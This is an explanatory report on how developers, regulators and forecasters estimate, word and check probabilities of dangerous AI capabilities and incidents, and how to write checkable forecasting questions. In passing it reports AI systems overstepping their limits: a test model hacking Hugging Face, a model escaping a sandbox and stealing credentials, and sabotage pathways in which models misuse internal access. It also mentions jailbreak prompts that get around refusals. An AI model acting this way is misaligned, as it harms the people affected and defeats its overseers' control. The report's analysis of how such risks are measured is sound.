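# Reporting, Reconciling and Checking Probability Estimates of Dangerous AI Capabilities and Incidents

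## What these probability estimates are and who makes them

A probability estimate of AI risk gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event will happen within a stated period. The event may be an AI system gaining a dangerous ability or causing a serious accident. Developers (the companies that train the most advanced AI models), regulators and independent forecasters all make these estimates, and their numbers often differ widely.

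On September 9, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI developer Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Two days later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies and panels, launched a new set of forecasts in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). For comparison, it cited its panel of AI experts, whose median estimate was a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the world's population by 2050.

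The panel's event is broader than Hubinger's, because it includes any catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population by 2050, while his requires everyone to die within a decade. An expert who gives 2% to the panel's event can therefore give at most 2% to his, so the two estimates differ by a factor of five or more. Hubinger spoke for himself, and Anthropic has not officially assigned a 10% probability to human extinction, as Financial Express noted in *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He later added that the risk from today's models remains low.

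People who answer the same question can disagree even more widely. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors answered 60–80%, others called the risk low, and a third group thought too little is known to make any estimate.

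Other disagreements come partly from careless retelling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of ..." (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute reports his figure as a 25% chance of human extinction, which is a much stronger claim because a civilization can survive a catastrophe.

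### Capability, declaration, incident and harm

Estimates about a particular AI model usually concern one of four events, which are easy to run together.

A capability is something a model can do when a competent user tries to get it to, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in an operating system. Whether the model has a capability doesn't depend on whether anyone has discovered it. Developers define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise extra safeguards. A declaration that a model has reached a threshold is a judgment that people at the company make from test results. They can miss a real ability, or act out of caution on one the model lacks. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous for general release, then later distributed it anyway. *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a column in The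 Straits Times, recalls that nothing followed except greater curiosity about the company.

An incident is a real-world event in which an AI system caused harm or acted without authorization. One example is the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face by a model that OpenAI was testing. Financial Express also describes an experiment in which a model broke out of a simulated sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and stole credentials. The experiment is evidence of what the model can do and is inclined to do, but it isn't an incident because it happened inside a controlled test.

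An estimate of harm, meaning the damage that results, must specify how much damage counts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute set the threshold for its panel's question on a major harm event at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, gave more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as examples of a "catastrophic" outcome. The dollar figures are nearly the same, but the survey's death figure is 20,000 times as large.

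The four probabilities can differ widely for one model, as an invented example shows. A forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a new model can attack a power grid's control systems without human help. If it can, she puts the chance that the developer declares this within a year at 60%. If it can't, she still puts the chance of a precautionary declaration at 5%. She puts the chance of an incident, meaning a real break-in at a grid operator, at 10% if the model has the ability and 1% if it doesn't, since a weaker model can still help a human attacker. If a break-in happens, she thinks there is a 5% chance that it causes more than $1 billion in damage.

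| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | assumed | 40% |
| The developer declares the threshold reached | 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.05 | 27% |
| An incident occurs | 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.01 | 4.6% |
| Harm above $1 billion follows | 0.046 × 0.05 | 0.23% |

One person holds all four estimates without contradiction, even though the largest is more than 170 times the smallest. If a developer published the 40% and an insurer the 0.23%, a newspaper could easily report, mistakenly, that they disagreed. The declaration brings safeguards that should make an incident less likely, so a rise in the 27% would not necessarily raise the figures below it.

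### Calibration, and what one outcome can show

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives a probability of, say, 10% happen about 10% of the time. Suppose Ana answers ten questions like "Will this developer report in the coming year that one of its models broke into an outside system?" She gives a probability of 80% to five of the events, and four of those happen. She gives 20% to the other five, and one of those happens. In both groups, her probabilities match the frequencies exactly.

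Ben's estimates also match how often the events happened, since he gave 50% to all ten and half of them happened. But Ben needed to know only the average rate, and his estimates give a regulator no reason to inspect one developer before another. Ana's estimates do, because they have a quality that Ben's lack, which forecasters call resolution. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a study of how well language models forecast, instructed the models to match probabilities to frequencies and to give higher probabilities to the events that occur than to those that do not. Scoring rules, the formulas used to grade probabilities afterwards, reward both.

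Ten forecasts are too few to establish calibration. Even if each of Ana's probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, the tally would match them this closely only about one time in six.

A single outcome reveals very little about how good a forecast was. Events with a probability of 10% happen one time in ten, so neither outcome refutes a 10% forecast. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Humanity's survival to late 2036 would discredit neither Hubinger, who gives it a probability of just under 90%, nor the median expert, who gives it at least 98%. Extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, which is why Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, finds the usual remedy of setting a deadline and waiting "not wholly satisfactory" here. He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses of money or life, which people can observe and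 which may tell them something about the larger risks.

The lack of a track record matters most for the largest events. Experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) names this as the main weakness of surveys on the subject. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). They argue that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, but that extinction through AI resembles nothing in the past and no reliable theory covers it. They conclude that the probabilities "carry no authority by themselves". They limit this objection to existential risk, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting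 Research Institute's panel. Their argument is much weaker against forecasts of next year's incidents, because forecasters can check dozens of those against what happened.

### Developers, regulators and independent forecasters

Developers have the most information about their models. They know how they trained a model and can test it months before anyone outside the company uses it, with its safeguards switched off if they wish.

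Developers have incentives to give both low and high estimates. A low estimate makes it easier to release a model, and a developer that slows down for safety is at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, as MIT points out. Developers also largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, remarks that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution. A high estimate can also be good marketing. Warnings of extinction help sell the technology as powerful, according to Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Developers accuse each other of this too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of its Mythos model "fear-based marketing", according to Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic*, which adds that Altman has himself spoken repeatedly of existential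 risk.

The writer Scott Alexander rejects the marketing explanation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that people arrive at high estimates without a commercial motive, but it doesn't rule out that some companies adjust their estimates for commercial reasons. The pressures to overstate and understate risk probably affect different estimates. A high estimate of what some future system might do has little effect on a developer's business today, whereas a high estimate for the model it hopes to release next month may oblige it to add safeguards or wait. Mythos doesn't fit this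 pattern well, because Anthropic called a current model too dangerous for general release and limited access to selected companies.

Regulators rely on what developers show them and what they can test themselves, which varies from model to model. CBS News reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but that Anthropic had not shared Claude Mythos 5.1 with any security body outside the United States. The European Union leaves much of the estimating to developers. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, asks them to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and compare the result with risk tiers they defined beforehand.

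A regulator will be blamed for a disaster after giving it a low probability, but giving a high one means having to defend expensive restrictions, perhaps for years in which nothing happens. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that limits people's freedom because of a probability estimate owes the public an explanation of the estimate, which the forecaster has to provide.

Independent forecasters neither build nor regulate the models, and they work mostly from public evidence. Some specialize in AI, while others are superforecasters, generalists whom organizers select for their record of accurate forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential and catastrophic risk with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which Rose Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute. The group partly overlaps with government, since MIT's 272 experts included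 policymakers and staff of government safety institutes. Surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, because they may be more likely to work in it.

This group is rewarded mainly with reputation, and accuracy is only one way to earn it. Harford recalls Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who prospered by advertising his successes. An alarming estimate attracts attention. A low estimate for a rare event is safer for someone with a record to protect, because it will look right in almost every year even if it is too low. Panelists today are also unlikely to be held accountable for their forecasts about 2100.

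The newest independent forecasts come from AI models. The institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook takes the median of four models' forecasts. In September 2026, that median was a 6% probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure. Individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Anthropic or OpenAI developed each of the four models, so the institute is independent of both companies but relies on their models for these forecasts.

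### Conditional estimates, absolute risk and marginal risk

Most of the numbers so far are unconditional, meaning they cover every way the future might go. A conditional estimate applies only if a stated condition is met. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts an ordinary question, whether a party will win an election, with a conditional one, how its victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

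People can easily leave out an estimate's conditions when they repeat the number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance if someone develops AI that can outperform humans at every task. A respondent who doubted that such AI would ever exist could give that answer and still think the overall risk was small. MIT's result that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years assumes that governments and organizations add no new AI-specific safeguards.

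An unconditional estimate is an average of conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each condition is. Suppose two forecasters agree that the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is 8% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is not. One thinks rapid progress is 25% likely, so her unconditional estimate is 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 1% = 2.75%. The other thinks it is 75% likely, so the same calculation gives 6.25%. A reader who saw only the two unconditional estimates could not tell that the forecasters disagree only about how likely rapid progress is.

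A conditional estimate does not isolate the effect of its condition. In the Automated AI Risk Outlook, each model's probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose when the model assumed that AI capabilities six months ahead would match the 75th percentile of its own forecast. For the group, the probability rose by a factor of 1.42. Some of that rise may come from other things that tend to accompany fast progress, such as hurried releases or a race between companies, so slowing AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk by the same factor.

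Absolute risk is the total probability of a harm with the model on the market. Marginal risk is the part the model adds, compared with a world that lacks the model but is otherwise the same, including its competitors. If the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is 6% without a new model and 6.5% with it, the absolute risk is 6.5% and the marginal risk is half a percentage point. The developer can truthfully call its contribution small. But if ten successive releases each add half a point, the yearly chance rises to 11%, although no single release appears to be the cause.

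The share of a risk that forecasters attribute to AI is a different quantity. The same four models gave 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, compared with the 6% for AI. The risk in a world without AI could be higher than the remaining 2.5 percentage points, because AI might also prevent a pandemic or a war that would otherwise have happened.

In Europe, the choice between marginal and absolute risk affects whether a developer has to publish a summary of its safety report. CSET explains that the Code of Practice requires a summary only if the model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and only as far as is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a summary for a model with high absolute risk if equally dangerous models are already on the market.

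## What developers and regulators publish now

Developers publish a lot about the dangers of their models but rarely give probabilities. Most of the leading companies have a safety framework, a standing policy based on their capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. When these companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what they concluded.

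A framework commits a developer to actions, such as adding safeguards before releasing a model that has reached a threshold. The developer must judge whether the model has reached the threshold, but can do so without stating the probability that it has or the probability of any resulting harm. Most published judgments are therefore in words.

### Anthropic's four ratings

In February 2026 Anthropic published its first report under the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and takes account of safeguards as well as abilities. It rates four kinds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

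| Risk | What could happen | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model misuses its access inside an organization and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Models speed up technical progress so much that they upset the balance of power or, if they have dangerous goals, cause catastrophic harm themselves | Very low |
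| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to gain access to such weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

The executive summary, where Anthropic presents these ratings, gives no percentage or time period for any of them. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, over a single year or over the whole time the models are in use. Readers can tell that Anthropic considers the risk from new weapons greater than the risk from automated research, but not whether it is twice or a hundred times as great. Likewise, a change of rating, such as the one Anthropic made in August 2026, can show whether Anthropic's estimate rose or fell, but not by how much.

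The event is also loosely defined. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deliberately adopts no legal definition. Its examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems. Two people could agree on every fact about a crisis and still disagree over whether it had fundamentally destabilized global systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could estimate the probability that a tenth of the world's population would die because anyone can tell, at least in principle, whether that has happened.

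Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that would greatly raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by a relative 50% or more. A 50% increase could take the risk from 2% to 3% or from 0.02% to 0.03%, so readers can't tell how likely a catastrophe is without the starting figure.

Anthropic also describes how the likelihood of sabotage depends on how people use the models. It would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. These conditional estimates, given in words rather than numbers, show that the risk grows as companies hand over more work, but nobody could use them to calculate the risk for a company halfway between the two cases.

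The fourth rating, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", is especially hard to interpret because "low" might describe either the forecaster's best guess or her overall probability. Suppose she is 90% sure that a risk is 0.1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5%. Her overall probability is 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%, almost six times her best guess. In cases like this, most of the risk comes from the chance that the best guess is badly wrong, so "substantial uncertainty" may matter more than "low risk".

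Anthropic assesses the marginal risk of its own systems and also what it calls absolute risk, the level of risk the industry would impose "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours". Absolute risk usually includes whatever competitors actually do, so Anthropic's conditional estimate is narrower. If a less careful competitor released a dangerous model without safeguards, the real risk could be high even while both of Anthropic's assessments stayed low.

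Anthropic believes that its rating of sabotage risk, "very low but not negligible", holds for both its own share of the risk and the industry total. The phrase is broad enough to cover both, even if the total is several times as large.

The argument behind the sabotage rating is much more detailed than the rating. Anthropic describes eight pathways by which sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. For each, it considers how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest steps would be, then lists the factors that make the pathway unlikely and grades them as weak, moderate or strong. The pathways end in intermediate outcomes, and something further would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to occur. Anthropic expects the overwhelming majority of the risk it is considering to involve one of these outcomes or something similar.

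This structure lets an outside expert accept most of the argument and dispute one factor, which a bare percentage would not allow. However, the grades don't give an overall probability. Most people would call both a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance "unlikely", yet if the eight pathways were independent, the chance that at least one occurred would be about 7.7% (1 − 0.99⁸) at 1% each and about 0.8% at 0.1% each. But the pathways aren't independent, because Anthropic relies on the same few findings about the model's training, behavior and abilities for most of them. It acknowledges that a large change in any one of these findings could substantially increase the risk.

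### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds that matter for its current models, High and Critical. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its standard for the probability of such harm is less specific: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised stronger requirements to back this standard.

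In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated ChatGPT Agent as High while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, and it later did the same for GPT-5. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who couldn't say for sure that ChatGPT Agent had the ability but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without extensive safeguards. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and flagging suspicious ones for expert review.

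METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests frontier models, notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also took a precautionary approach to their biological thresholds. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence. This is a sensible policy for safeguards, since the first definitive evidence might be an attack. But a precautionary classification shows much less about how likely the developer thinks the danger is than about when it chose to be careful.

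OpenAI's statements on cyberattacks followed a similar course. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 18, 2025), OpenAI judged that its new programming model did not reach High in cybersecurity, but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". The successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, also fell short, according to the *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated this model as High because it could not "rule out the possibility" that the model was capable enough, though it had no definitive evidence.

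The system card treats GPT-5.3-Codex reaching the "high" threshold for cybersecurity as a possibility, but Sam Altman stated it as a fact in a post, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed the model was good enough to pass the threshold. If the card had given a probability of, say, 30%, the difference between its claim and the other two would have been obvious.

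Six months later OpenAI went through the same steps with the higher threshold, Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that "preliminary evidence" suggested Astra "may meet" the threshold. On September 1, *Path to Astra*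 (2026) stated that the company now believed it did.

The evidence for the last step was substantial. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on the second test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system.

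OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but did not estimate the remaining risk. It published several percentages that a reader might mistake for such an estimate. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are shares of test cases, and an attacker may be able to try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried five times would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. Turning a refusal rate into a probability of harm would require estimates of how many people will try, how many attempts each will make, how often OpenAI's other safeguards will stop them, and how often an answer from the model would be enough to cause severe harm.

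### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

Taken literally, OpenAI's August 7 statement means only that its probability that Astra had reached Critical was too high for the company to rule this out. The announcement doesn't specify how low the probability would have to be. If the threshold was 0.1%, the statement would be true whether the probability was 1% or 60%.

In conversation, saying that you "can't rule out" something suggests that you think it's unlikely. Someone who thinks rain is more likely than not will normally say that it will probably rain. The phrase is weaker evidence of a low estimate when it appears in a company's safety announcement. OpenAI published its statement within days of the first results, while tests were still running, so it had good reason to choose words that would remain true whatever the tests showed.

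OpenAI did not need a precise number for its decision either. Suppose extra safeguards cost a developer $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion if the model has the dangerous ability. Without them, the expected loss is $1 billion multiplied by the probability that the model has the ability, which exceeds $10 million when that probability is above 1%. A developer that estimates the probability at 1.5% should therefore add the safeguards, as should one that estimates it at 60%, and both can truthfully say that they could not rule the ability out.

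The difference matters for other people's decisions. The announcement would not help a hospital with old software decide when to replace it. The hospital might do so this year if there is a 60% chance that a new model can break into well-defended systems by itself, but keep to its usual schedule if the chance is 1%.

The vague wording also leaves readers unable to tell how much OpenAI learned in August. Suppose that by September 1 it was 90% sure that Astra met the threshold, or odds of 9 to 1. The published wording would fit a starting estimate of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) or 1% (odds of 1 to 99). If OpenAI started at 60%, the later tests multiplied the odds by 6 and mostly confirmed what it already suspected. If it started at 1%, they multiplied the odds by 891 and overturned its view.

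A developer can also be unable to rule out an ability either because of what its tests showed or because it has no good tests. A company that had never tested a model's cyber skills could not rule out any of them. OpenAI gave more information than that by citing strong results and expert judgment. This makes a probability of 1% less plausible than if OpenAI had said only that it could not rule the ability out, but it still leaves a wide range of possible probabilities.

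### Promises to forecast

Ratings and thresholds describe models that already exist. In its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI also promised to forecast how risks would develop, so that it would have time to prepare safeguards. A dedicated team would make the forecasts and report regularly to an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI did not promise to publish these reports, so forecasts may exist that no one outside the company has seen.

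OpenAI's public forecast in November 2025 that models would cross the High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future" fits the purpose of that promise. The warning was timely, since OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High 79 days later. But the forecast was almost impossible to get wrong, because OpenAI set no date and could have defended "near" even if the crossing had taken a year. It is also uncertain whether the forecast came true in February, since OpenAI had predicted that a model would cross the threshold and then announced only that it couldn't rule out that one had.

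A forecast from 2023 would have another problem, because the threshold has since changed. In the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first condition for Critical was that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". By 2026 the condition referred to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to meet. The second condition stayed the same. OpenAI's summary of why Astra qualifies closely follows the newer wording of the first condition. Someone who predicted in 2023 that no model would reach Critical before 2027 could therefore reasonably argue that the September designation does not prove her wrong. OpenAI warned in 2023 that its thresholds were speculative and that it would refine them.

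Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 of its framework on September 22, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its researchers had published forecasts the year before in a separate paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. METR includes the paper in a short list of work on forecasting dangerous capabilities and points to its section of expert forecasts. A developer can evidently get such forecasts from experts and publish them. A commitment in the company's framework would oblige it to repeat the exercise for its next model, which a research paper does not.

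### The European Code's request for timelines

The European Union's Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published on July 10, 2025, contains such a commitment. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not listed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

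Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has reproduced in full online, requires a signatory's framework to contain "estimates of timelines" for each systemic risk that has tiers. These estimate when the company can "reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. They "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and they may draw on surveys, combined forecasts and work with other developers. The company must justify its estimates and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

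This Measure defines the event fairly precisely. A company only has to "have" the model, so a model it uses internally counts even if it is never sold. The Measure concerns when a model reaches a tier, and companies usually define tiers by capability, so these timelines don't estimate the chance of harm.

The wording is much less precise about the form of the answer. Companies must provide an estimate, but ranges and distributions are optional. "Between 2027 and 2029" would count as a time range even if the company did not say how confident it was. That range is a much stronger claim if the company is 95% sure the date will fall within it than if it is 50% sure.

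METR's template shows what a fuller answer could look like. It has blanks for the probability that the company will exceed its current highest tier within a given number of months, for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date, and for the justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. A company that filled in a 60% probability within 12 months, with percentiles at 4, 10 and 30 months, would be estimating a 10% chance that it will pass the tier within 4 months and a 10% chance that it will take longer than 30. A regulator could use those figures to decide when its own preparations must be ready. Four months after the Code appeared, OpenAI publicly wrote "in the near future", which is neither a range nor a distribution.

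The public may never see the answers. Signatories must notify the EU's AI Office of their frameworks, but METR's template provides for publishing only summaries, and only "as necessary". Outsiders therefore might not know whether a company gave the AI Office a full probability distribution or a single vague sentence. This limits the Measure's value to independent forecasters, who would learn most from estimates by people with access to unreleased models.

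The Measure also depends on there always being a higher tier to forecast. METR's template includes a reminder for companies to define at least one tier beyond what their models can already do. OpenAI's scale ends at Critical, which Astra has now reached in cybersecurity. If OpenAI uses its own thresholds as risk tiers under the Code, it will have to define a higher one before it can estimate when its models will reach it.

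Under the Code, companies can also estimate the probability and severity of harm without numbers. METR's template allows estimates to be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and its examples include both risk scores and probability distributions. But if a company set itself a numerical limit, anyone checking a rating of "low" against it would first have to turn the rating into a number. METR mentions one proposed limit of this kind, no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

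Regulators may not be well placed to challenge the forecasts they receive. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the experts who led the drafting worried that the AI Office had too little capacity to follow where the technology was heading. They wrote that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier" and think about its consequences for the Office, and they recommended a technical foresight unit. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, but the chapter states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

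### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks (Anthropic, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). The law also covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and exempts smaller companies from some requirements. Anthropic supported it partly because it gives developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures.

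A company required to describe how it assesses risk can comply whether its procedure produces a probability or a rating such as "very low". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, similarly relies on published safety protocols and incident reports, and a protocol can be complete without a probability estimate. The European Measure is more demanding because it calls for a forecast, not just a description of how companies would make one.

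SB 53 gives a legal definition of catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, which Anthropic's ratings lack. Anthropic chose not to use that definition in its *Risk Report* and deals with the law's requirements in a separate compliance framework. A risk that Anthropic rated "very low" in February may therefore not be very low under California's definition, which may cover smaller disasters than Anthropic had in mind.

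## Defining the event so that the estimate can be checked

Nobody can score the warning "AI may soon enable serious cyberattacks" because it lacks a resolution criterion, a written rule that decides whether the event happened. Someone who believed the warning two years ago and someone who dismissed it could both claim to have been right, because they could still argue about what counts as "soon", how bad an attack must be and how much AI must have contributed. Adding a percentage would not settle these questions. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares a resolution criterion to a legal contract. People who read it should be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether an outcome satisfies it.

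### Turning a warning into a question

A checkable definition specifies the event, its minimum size, which models and safeguards are included, how much AI must have contributed to it, and the deadline. It also specifies which source will be used to judge whether the event happened, and what to do if that source stops publishing.

The event in this case is an attack on a real organization, so a laboratory demonstration doesn't count. Ordinary words need to be defined as carefully as technical ones. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about cultured meat in restaurants. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute.

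The size threshold can change which disasters count. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets it at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Forecasting Research Institute's question on major harm uses 50 deaths or $100 billion. A malfunction that did $5 billion in damage and killed nobody would meet only the Metaculus threshold, and one that killed 60 people and did little damage would meet only the institute's. Metaculus also sets its damage threshold in 2021 dollars. Without a price year, a damage threshold becomes easier to reach as prices rise. With inflation of 3% a year, $1 billion would buy about half as much in 2050 as in 2026.

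For a capability, the writer has to specify whether testers switch off the model's safeguards and what tools they give it. For real attacks, it is simpler to cover every general-purpose model in whatever form the attackers use it, including stolen copies and models with their safeguards removed.

Causation is the hardest part of the event to define. Manifold's *AI safety activist causes significant AI catastrophe to slow capabilities development?*, a question on a site where users bet play money, requires AI to be a "necessary cause" of the harm. Someone then has to judge what the attackers would have managed without AI, which the evidence may never settle. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* uses a test based on who was in control. It counts a campaign that people start but an AI largely leads, but not one in which people merely use AI as a tool, and the question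 will be voided if the case falls in between. A commenter on Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* objected that causation in such cases is "never direct and unambiguous", and pointed out that a public repository of AI incidents already listed a man who had used ChatGPT to plan a bombing.

A more practical rule counts attacks in which AI performed specified steps that investigators can find in computer logs, such as writing the attack code. This will include some attacks that people would have carried out without AI, so the estimate covers attacks that involve AI, not the marginal risk that AI adds.

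The deadline needs a date, a time zone and a statement of what must happen by then. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) is a good model. An export control rule counts if its effective date falls between November 4, 2025 and July 31, 2026, Eastern Time, even if the government delays enforcement.

Forecasters may want to predict what the deciding source will publish, or they may want to predict the truth and treat the source as a good approximation to it. For the second kind of question, Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* tells writers to list fallback sources. In one pandemic question, Metaculus relied on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for unemployment figures and accepted a New York Times article if the bureau's data became unavailable.

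Missing data is a common reason that forecasting questions cannot be scored. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models to write 1,499 questions and hired an expert forecaster to check the outcomes of 100. The expert found that three could not be scored fairly, because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one and the named sources for the other two did not publish the required figures. The researchers estimate that Metaculus has annulled, or withdrawn without scoring, about 8% of its questions.

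With all seven parts filled in, the warning could become this question:

> Will a cyberattack that begins between January 1 and December 31, 2027 (UTC) cause at least $1 billion in direct losses, in 2026 US dollars, by June 30, 2028? The attack counts only if a general-purpose AI model, with or without its developer's safeguards, found the security flaw, wrote the attack code or operated inside a victim's network. Attacks inside a test environment do not count. A national cybersecurity agency in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union must confirm the model's role in a public report by June 30, 2028, and either that report or a victim's financial filing must include the amount of the loss. If these agencies stop publishing such reports, three people named in advance will decide by majority vote, using public evidence. Any "no" before June 30, 2028 is provisional.

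The three people in the fallback resemble what Metaculus calls a Resolution Council, an individual or group with the authority to settle a question. Metaculus reserves these councils for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the platform.

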